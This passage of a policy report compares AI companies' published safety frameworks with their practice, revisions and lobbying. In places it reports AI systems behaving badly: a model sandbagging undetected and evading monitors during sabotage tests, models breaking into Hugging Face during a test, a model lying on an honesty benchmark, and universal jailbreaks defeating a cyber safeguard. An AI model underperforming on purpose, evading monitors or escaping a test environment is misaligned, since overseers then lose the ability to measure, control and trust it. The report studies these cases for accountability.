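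| Risk category | Tiers in the governance framework | What Astra's card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | A Critical rating, defined in nearly the same words as Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biological and chemical safeguards at the High level; biology scores short of the provisional marks for Critical |
| Harmful manipulation | None described | No matching section |
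| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Tests of alignment and monitoring, but no tier |

A reader can translate one cyberattack rating into the other, so the missing tier is mostly a formal omission. OpenAI had no tiers to assign for manipulation, and its framework says that monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand.

The lack of a rating for loss of control is more serious because OpenAI published much of the evidence for one. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers asked it to, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. In another test, Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours without expert guidance. It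 took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, which had stronger protections.

Whether that amounts to Tier 2 depends largely on how often a model must escape detection to do so "reliably". The card doesn't show whether OpenAI's decision-makers put Astra in Tier 2 and accepted the remaining risk, put it in Tier 1, or never considered which tier applied.

OpenAI's wording gives it some defences. It promised to publish "details" of its assessments but never explicitly promised to publish tiers, and it wrote that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It could also have recorded them in its Model Report, which the framework distinguishes from the system card. But OpenAI equates that report with the transparency report required by SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Pointing to an unpublished rating would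 therefore be a weak answer to the complaint about disclosure.

There is strong evidence that the tiers were missing from the cards, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI failed to assess the risks. Whether the omission broke the law is unresolved. By 29 September, OpenAI had listed six changes to Astra's card, none of which added a tier.

In the Codex dispute, critics accused OpenAI of departing from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI used that framework but may have neglected its governance framework, which is the one California can clearly enforce. The second dispute fits the evidence that OpenAI's decision-makers work mainly from the Preparedness Framework.

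### Was Astra the first Critical model?

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the level that calls for a halt in development. Some critics think the company should have given an earlier model that rating.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, several experts argued that those models already met the definition. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project: "I think a plain reading of it would say yes". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report.

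Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. One route to the Critical level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the incident may not have included the most severe kind. A second route requires a model to be able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. This route doesn't depend on severity levels, so the dispute would be about whether the target was well enough protected and the strategy new enough.

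OpenAI said in August that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, as High, and that Astra had not been involved. The other model in the incident was unreleased and more capable than Sol. OpenAI's August and September announcements about Astra's rating don't explain why the unreleased model fell short of Critical. The unreleased model's rating mattered even though no customer could use it, because the halt rule applies during development.

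In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Not For Private Gain points out that Astra reached that level with no update, and says that OpenAI's safeguards were "being improvised at the moment of need". This may not be a breach, since OpenAI stated an expectation rather than a promise. But without an update, outsiders had no earlier standard to compare with the safeguards that OpenAI chose for Astra.

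OpenAI seems to have followed its procedure for the release. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report and withheld details that might help attackers. So the public can see that OpenAI completed the required steps, but has to trust the company's judgement that the safeguards met a standard written while the model was waiting for release.

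### A number at xAI and a missing week at Google

The clearest mismatch involves xAI's numerical limit on lying. In August 2025, the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test.

xAI's justification was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. As Gallagher describes the rule, it had no such exception. She argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. One could reply that a test of honesty in conversation says little about a tool that mostly writes code. That would be a reason to write an exception into the framework before the release.

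xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49 per cent, just inside the limit. Perhaps the company trained the model to be more honest, or perhaps it aimed for the pass mark. The score alone cannot distinguish the two, which is a weakness of published numbers. Their strength is that anyone can compare 71.9 with 50, whereas an argument about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk can go on indefinitely.

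Google's case is less clear. Its Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

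The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run extra safety evaluations, and that these had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's equivalent of a system card). Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

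She presents that as an inference. If Google did run extra evaluations before the launch, as its second answer said, it may have kept its rule about testing and merely told the public a week late. If its first answer was right and Deep Think ran on the old model, the jump in Deep Think's score still looks like a material increase in performance. Outsiders don't know when Google ran those extra evaluations or what they covered.

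### Rules that companies kept at a cost

Alleged breaches attract more attention than rules that companies keep, so a list of disputes understates how often companies comply. The best-documented case of a company slowing its work to follow its rules is OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026. According to OpenAI, it delayed parts of the model's development and release, and did not restart a large training run for future versions until 28 August. When it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

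OpenAI said the pause did not cover research or customer products, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Hugging Face incident was also a reason for the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the framework alone.

Still, OpenAI had evidence it could have used to argue for a lower rating. In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one set. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts, who had watched Astra break into a browser and an operating system. It announced that Astra might be Critical before the public had access to the model, when hardly anyone outside the company could have contradicted a lower rating. This is good evidence that the framework can affect decisions even when it is expensive to follow.

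The Codex launch is a smaller example. OpenAI rated the model High before it had firm evidence, though it could have waited. It then added monitoring and limited access, accepting that these measures would affect some legitimate security researchers.

OpenAI's board seems to have intervened as well. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for information also caused delays on many other occasions. He also said the company did not push back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Kolter is not an independent source, but he was testifying in court, where a false statement would carry a risk.

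Obeying the rules for dangerous models is only part of compliance, because a company can avoid those rules by deciding that a model isn't dangerous enough. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing some thresholds would have required Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building.

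Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. His account is still a reason to look closely when a company decides that a model falls below a threshold. Such a decision breaks no visible rule, and it usually produces less public evidence than a decision that the model has crossed the threshold.

### What has come out about unpublished rules

Companies' system cards are the best source on the rules their decision-makers use, because they sometimes describe a working rule while explaining a result. The Codex card describes several working rules that aren't in the Preparedness Framework.

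OpenAI used three tests to identify a High cyber model, covering professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and complete attacks on a simulated network. It called passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be considered High. The Safety Advisory Group and the leadership had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was below High because it was not consistent enough. The framework defined High but did not say that one failed test could keep a model below it.

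Under another working rule, OpenAI counts a model's refusal to answer a question in a biology test as a success when deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. This strict rule prevents refusals from making a model seem less capable than it is.

The card also shows how much weakness in a safeguard OpenAI would tolerate. The company had outside testers attack the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that defeat a safeguard across many tasks. In 1,375 hours, they found six that worked on every sample task and 14 that worked on most. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it obtained forbidden help on 78 per cent of a set of cyber requests.

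OpenAI decided that the testers' six complete jailbreaks were "not blocking", meaning that it did not have to delay the launch because of them, and said it would fix them. It concluded that the remaining risk was sufficiently minimised, mainly because jailbreaks would be hard to discover and its monitoring could still catch people who used them. So in February 2026 OpenAI treated "sufficiently minimize" as compatible with several known universal jailbreaks. A careful outside reader might not have guessed that from the framework, though it allows OpenAI to count monitoring as a safeguard in its own right.

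Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI does not say in the card whether finding one would have blocked the release.

Outsiders know that other internal rules exist but cannot read them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over such decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the board document that sets out the committee's authority. Whoever interprets the phrase can therefore decide which releases the committee can stop.

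Leaks have provided less reliable evidence, mostly about practice. In an August letter to OpenAI, a group of state Attorneys General (2026) quoted a press report that earlier tests had produced "cases in which monitoring systems had been disconnected". They also quoted four people familiar with the company's training practices, who said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several evaluations running at once. The letter repeats what journalists heard from insiders, and it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI had permission to switch the monitors off.

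OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face incident. Five months earlier, in the Codex card, the company had described a monitoring system "running over all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds". A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools, and a test may use a nonstandard one, so both statements could be true. But a reader in February could easily have assumed that OpenAI was monitoring its most dangerous tests too.

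## Do companies change the published rule when it becomes costly?

A company whose practice no longer matches its promise can make them match by rewriting the promise. Suppose Larkfield learns on Tuesday that its outside testers are late. On Wednesday it publishes a framework that no longer requires them, and on Thursday it releases the model. Its published and internal rules now match, but the legislator who let a testing bill fail because of the old promise is no better off than if Larkfield had broken it.

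Companies also have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since the first ones were partly guesses about models that nobody had built. A revision counts as learning if evidence shows that a different rule would protect people as well or better, and as a retreat if the old rule would still protect people but has become too expensive or difficult to follow. A retreat can be justified, and a single revision can be partly learning and partly retreat. Anthropic provides the most material for telling them apart, because it has published nine versions of its policy and a log of the changes.

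### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level specified the safeguards required for models with certain dangerous abilities. The company committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those safeguards. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

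In a footnote, Anthropic said that a model could drop to a lower level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not because a rival had released something similar. It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

Anthropic also promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that the next rule would always be ready in time. It acknowledged that revisions were likely, comparing the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it".

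### The first rewrite

Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024, a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the first version.

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy allowed six months.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy, although the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The new policy removed the ambiguity.
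- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic began to keep track of these omissions.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the old policy required, which was room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. The new policy asked for informal estimates instead.

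Anthropic mainly changed its practice only in the third case. In the others it changed or clarified the rule. A three-day delay hardly justifies doubling the interval, but Anthropic gave another reason, that the short deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. Both this change and the decision to drop a precise margin sound like learning from experience. Nobody knew how to measure the margin, so it gave readers more assurance than the tests could support.

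The change to the rule on autonomous replication is harder to judge. Under the first version, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on tasks meant to detect early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint would face more tests, and Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger before it understood the threat well, and that abilities at that level didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. It may have been right, but its log doesn't give its latest model's score on the original tasks, so readers can't tell whether the old trigger was about to take effect.

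The same rewrite made the policy stricter in other ways. It required Anthropic to show that a model was well short of each threshold, and to treat the model as dangerous if Anthropic couldn't show this. It also added a threshold for models that could automate AI research.

### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Anthropic loosened its safety policy twice in the eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on 22 May 2025.

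The first change, on 31 March, ended the promise to define each level's tests before training a model at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic would soon have had to keep the promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the dropped promise, but the entry for the same date on the company's update page mentions only the commitment that replaced it.

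The second change came eight days before the release. ASL-3 security is meant to stop thieves from taking a model's weights. The only insiders the earlier text excluded from this requirement were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a state's control. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic explained the change by saying that ASL-3 was meant to address the danger of many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which it thought would more likely result from a jailbreak than from a theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. Anthropic based this argument on the threat and didn't mention cost, as one would expect if it had learned something. But the argument doesn't depend on events of May 2025, so Anthropic could have made the change a year earlier. A reader would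 want to know whether its security would have met the old standard on the day of the release.

### The end of the promise to hold back

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that every version up to 2.2 kept the commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. It also introduced the split between company plans and industry recommendations, and the promises to delay that depend on competitors. The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in an announcement and in the policy form a five-step argument.

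1. The danger depends on all developers together, so a careful company that pauses alone only leaves the pace to careless ones. This is the collective action problem.
2. Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would prevent this. When a model crossed one, the company would publish its evidence, and other companies and governments would act. In practice, the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end.
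3. Governments had moved slowly and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
4. No company may be able to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".
5. Anthropic could have defined the unfinished levels so that they were easy to meet. It thought this would betray the spirit of the policy, so it changed the promise openly before its models reached those levels.

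Anthropic replaced the old commitment with regular Risk Reports, outside review of some of them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap contains public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as "hard commitments".

Some narrower changes received less attention. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while those in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cover only chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 also does not include the first version's definition of a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The announcement mentions neither difference.

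### Did Anthropic need to give up the promise?

Anthropic could have made the first step of the argument in 2023. It knew then that rivals might be careless, and it rejected their carelessness as an excuse in a footnote. It later learned that thresholds are ambiguous and governments are slow, but neither lesson shows that a model without adequate safeguards is safer than Anthropic had thought. By Anthropic's own account, then, this part of version 3.0 is a retreat, and the dispute is about whether it was justified.

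A narrower change might have been enough. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so it could have kept the general promise and added an exception like the one OpenAI had adopted ten months earlier. That exception came with a condition for using it and a duty to tell the public. Anthropic instead made holding back a duty in a few cases and a matter of judgement in most.

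Anthropic's influence on other companies makes its retreat more harmful. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If so, some companies may also follow Anthropic when it withdraws a strict promise.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity on the day of the change, Holden Karnofsky expects some people to be upset. He replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was making commitments it could not undo. This is a small case of acoustic separation, since careful readers knew that Anthropic could change its commitments, while people who knew only the headline thought it couldn't. Because most people rely on the headline,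 a warning in the details does not fully answer their complaint.

A better reply is that Anthropic changed the promise before the most demanding safeguards applied and published its reasons at length. If it had waited until a finished model failed the ASL-4 standard, critics would have had far less chance to object before the release. The Roadmap has also led to some real progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons safeguards and comparing its results with those of outside bounty hunters. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

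The case for a unilateral pause depends largely on how valuable it is for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, suggests that the company looks good to people who think its methods can solve the main safety problems, but that the outlook is grim for every developer if the problems go well beyond what those methods can solve. A pause gives up useful research on the first view, while on the second the research won't be enough and a company that keeps building mostly adds to the danger.

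More people now criticize the whole strategy. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a statement on Anthropic's risk-taking now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The statement was published the day before the company's stock market debut in November 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks both work with the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.

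### A threshold that moved as it came closer

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds, and that threshold is now the best test of what version 3.0 changed. In version 2.2, the higher of two such thresholds was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. A model that reached it would need at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states.

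The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3.0. The change probably spared Anthropic little extra work, because the company already had ASL-3 security and was writing reports on the danger of sabotage by its models. A new category for sabotage also covers some of what the old threshold covered.

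Version 3.0 defined the remaining threshold as a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of its researchers. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods, two years of progress in one means an 81-fold improvement. Researchers could become twice as productive without coming close to that. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if a slowdown from other causes cancelled out the gains from AI.

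Each clarification made the threshold harder to reach than a reader might have assumed. The July change took effect on the 8th. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR later judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the 15th, though most of the researchers involved thought it probably had not. METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2.

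On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company determined to avoid the threshold would presumably have kept denying that it had reached it. The announcement may be a benefit of version 3.0, because the pressure Karnofsky described, to find that models fall below a threshold, should ease when crossing one is less burdensome. But Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for its stock market listing, and Zinner found no separate notice in its newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be held liable for misleading investors in such filings, so securities law may explain the candour better than the policy does.

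When the threshold is met, the current policy calls for more security research, comprehensive records of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop, even if the company can't yet keep out state hackers. This is a weaker response than the old policy required, although the two thresholds aren't identical and the old one might not have applied until a particular model reached it.

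Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers needed to slow down.

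The policy doesn't seem to have required this delay. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead probably didn't apply, since Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay therefore supports Anthropic's claim that it will hold back without a binding rule. It is weaker evidence that the company will do so when investors object, since its shares rose almost 16 per cent that day. A voluntary pause also lets the company decide when it has done enough, whereas the old policy tied the end of a pause to a stated level of safeguards.

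### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the model's risk Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025, one day before OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. It dropped persuasion as a tracked danger. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. It had never rated a model above Medium for persuasion, so the old rule wasn't blocking a release at the time, but the change removed a limit that could have affected later models. Persuasion returned in May 2026, as harmful manipulation, in the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators.

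Version 2 also introduced OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards, which the company announced. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that the company no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models in most cases, and that its published list of changes didn't mention this. Version 2 did add the Safeguards Reports that featured in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

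OpenAI has not changed the text since then, even to add the condition it relied on in that dispute. If a company reinterprets the text instead of amending it, an unchanged framework can therefore hide more change than one with nine versions.

Google DeepMind has mostly widened its framework. It described the first version, in May 2024, as exploratory. In February 2025 it added a section on models that deceive their developers, and in September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. It added the lower tier of thresholds in April 2026. But in the February 2025 version, Google also warned that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic attracted far more criticism for a similar position a year later, but it was withdrawing a firmer promise than Google had ever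 made.

### The changes side by side

The table gives the main changes and the model release, or other decision, closest to each.

| Change | Date | Timing | Announced and explained? | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: replication trigger becomes a checkpoint | 15 October 2024 | 7 days before the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Loosened |
| Anthropic 2.0: testing interval goes from three months to six | 15 October 2024 | As above | Yes, with an admission of late tests | Loosened |
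| Anthropic 2.0: fixed testing methods and safety margin removed | 15 October 2024 | As above | Yes | Loosened |
| Anthropic 2.0: company must show that a model is well below each threshold | 15 October 2024 | As above | Yes | Tightened |
| Anthropic 2.1: promise to define the next level's tests dropped | 31 March 2025 | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | In the changelog, but not on the update page | Loosened |
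| Anthropic 2.2: more insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | 14 May 2025 | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Yes, as a minor revision | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0: unconditional promise to hold back ended | 24 February 2026 | Within three weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, at length | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0: Risk Reports and some outside review required | 24 February 2026 | As above | Yes | Tightened |
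| Anthropic 3.2: trustees can ask for outside review | 29 April 2026 | Before the August Risk Report | Yes | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.4: research threshold excludes gains offset by a slowdown | 8 July 2026 | Before the August Risk Report | Yes | Loosened |
| OpenAI 2: persuasion no longer tracked | 15 April 2025 | 1 day before o3 and o4-mini | Yes | Loosened |
| OpenAI 2: requirements may fall if a rival's safeguards are weaker | 15 April 2025 | As above | Yes | Loosened |
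| OpenAI 2: fewer tests of fine-tuned versions | 15 April 2025 | As above | Not in the list of changes | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind 2: adoption may depend on other developers | 4 February 2025 | 1 day before the general release of Gemini 2.0 | Stated in the framework | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind 3: manipulation threshold added | 22 September 2025 | About two months before Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Tightened |

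The companies announced most of these changes, including most of those that loosened a rule. Where Anthropic tightened its rules, the changes mainly concern what it must show, disclose or have reviewed, but it has weakened its duties to hold back or secure a model. Simply counting the changes in each direction would hide this difference, because a new reporting duty does not make up for a lost duty to stop.

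### Learning or retreat?

A company reads its rules most closely when it has a model to test against them, so both honest corrections and convenient ones tend to appear just before a release. The timing of a change is therefore not enough to establish the company's motive. Knowing what would have happened under the old wording is more useful.

An internal assessment from April or May 2025 would be the best evidence about that year's change to insider security. If Anthropic's security staff had concluded that the company met the old standard, or had proposed the narrower scope months earlier while studying likely thieves, the change probably reflected learning. If they had reported that the company would fail the standard and nobody could fix the problem by 22 May, it was a retreat. Scores on the original replication tasks would similarly help distinguish learning from retreat in the 2024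 change.

Readers can also check a company's explanation for changing a rule against later results. Anthropic said a longer interval between tests would improve them, so its tests after October 2024 should omit fewer of the basic techniques it admitted leaving out before. OpenAI said it could handle persuasion outside its framework, and it could show this by publishing how often it catches people using its models for political manipulation and what those people had done by the time they were caught.

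Several of the reasons in Version 3.0 depend on circumstances, which allows a different test. Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back partly because governments were inactive and rivals had made no such commitment. If those conditions change, its argument implies that it should make a firm promise again. If it instead finds new reasons not to, it probably dropped the old promise mainly because keeping it was burdensome.

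## Do companies ask lawmakers for what they promise the public?

Anthropic ended its general promise to hold back partly because governments had been slow to regulate AI. AI companies have some influence over how quickly governments act. They write to legislators, hire lobbyists and pay dues to trade associations, and some of their executives help fund election campaigns. A company that says it would lose too much by being careful alone has a particular reason to support laws that would require the same care from its rivals.

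OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have asked lawmakers for quite different things. OpenAI has changed its requests the most. In 2024 it opposed a California bill partly because the bill required outside evaluations and incident reports, but in 2026 it asked Congress to require outside audits and incident reports.

### When a company opposes a rule it already follows

A company that promises to follow a safety practice can oppose a law requiring every company to follow it without breaking that promise, which covers only its own conduct. Larkfield could therefore hire outside experts to test its models and also fight a bill that made such tests compulsory. It has a lobbying gap only because its chief executive publicly recommended such tests for every developer.

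Even then, Larkfield may have a good reason to object. Companies often argue that different states' laws will conflict, that a statute is too rigid for a technology that changes every few months, or that compliance costs too much, especially for small firms. Each reason implies a version of the law that the company should accept. If Larkfield is worried about conflicting laws, it should support a single national law with the same duty. If it is worried about rigidity, it should accept a duty that lets companies choose how to meet it, and if it is worried about small firms, it should accept an exemption for them. If lawmakers make the change and the company still objects, the reason it gave was probably not the main one.

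Whether a company has a lobbying gap also depends on dates. A company that opposed audits in 2024 and supports them in 2026 has changed its position. It had a lobbying gap only if it was already recommending audits to the public in 2024.

### Brussels, then Sacramento

In 2023, OpenAI lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a record of company positions. OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. That December, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which limited a model's release based on its capabilities, regardless of its intended use. So OpenAI promised the public a kind of rule that it had asked European lawmakers not to impose. Part of the reason could be that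 a company can rewrite a framework far more easily than the EU can rewrite a statute.

Google and Meta also lobbied to limit the duties on general-purpose models. All three companies seem to have avoided opposing the Act in public, according to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a survey whose author is openly critical of them. Officials therefore heard objections that voters mostly did not, which is a simple case of partial acoustic separation. OpenAI and Google later signed the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. Meta declined, so it has to show regulators in other ways that it complies (METR, 2026).

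California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols, assess risks, undergo independent audits and report safety incidents, with substantial fines for violations (CSET, *California's Approach to AI Governance*). Pluribus News reported an official tally in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. Eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

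OpenAI argued that the bill's outside evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Google registered as "Oppose Unless Amended". Meta formally registered only "Concerns", although the Future of Life Institute records that it lobbied against the bill. All three had signed the Seoul commitments that May. Opposing compulsory audits did not directly contradict those commitments, which mainly concerned frameworks and thresholds. But the companies had promised at Seoul to hold back dangerous models, and they then opposed a bill that would have let a state check their precautions.

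Anthropic registered "Support If Amended" and helped shape the final text. It then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The Future of Life Institute calls this cautious support, while the September 2025 survey calls it neutrality. Anthropic seems to have found the bill too demanding in its details. A year later, it wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

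### Senate Bill 53 and a letter with two readings

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while the legislature was still considering it. The company supported the bill's requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents, and its penalties for companies that break their commitments. It also suggested ways to strengthen the law later, such as requiring more detail about tests and letting regulators update the rules, and noted that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models.

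OpenAI instead wrote to Newsom, urging California to "harmonize" with federal and global rules and warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Harmonizing with the European code would have loosened SB 53's requirement that companies publish safety documents, because the code requires publication only where it is necessary for certain purposes.

Sources disagree on whether this letter opposed the bill. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, but the September 2025 survey lists it as an opponent, and several news reports from 2026 describe the company as lobbying against the law. OpenAI was interested enough in the bill to subpoena Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode who later criticised OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", according to The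 New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied, and traded away safety and liability provisions.

### The promise to hold back, written as a law

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky explained that he hoped lawmakers would treat companies' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation if political support was strong enough. New York's legislature came close to this in 2025. Its original RAISE Act barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes this clause as a way to force companies to follow their own policies.

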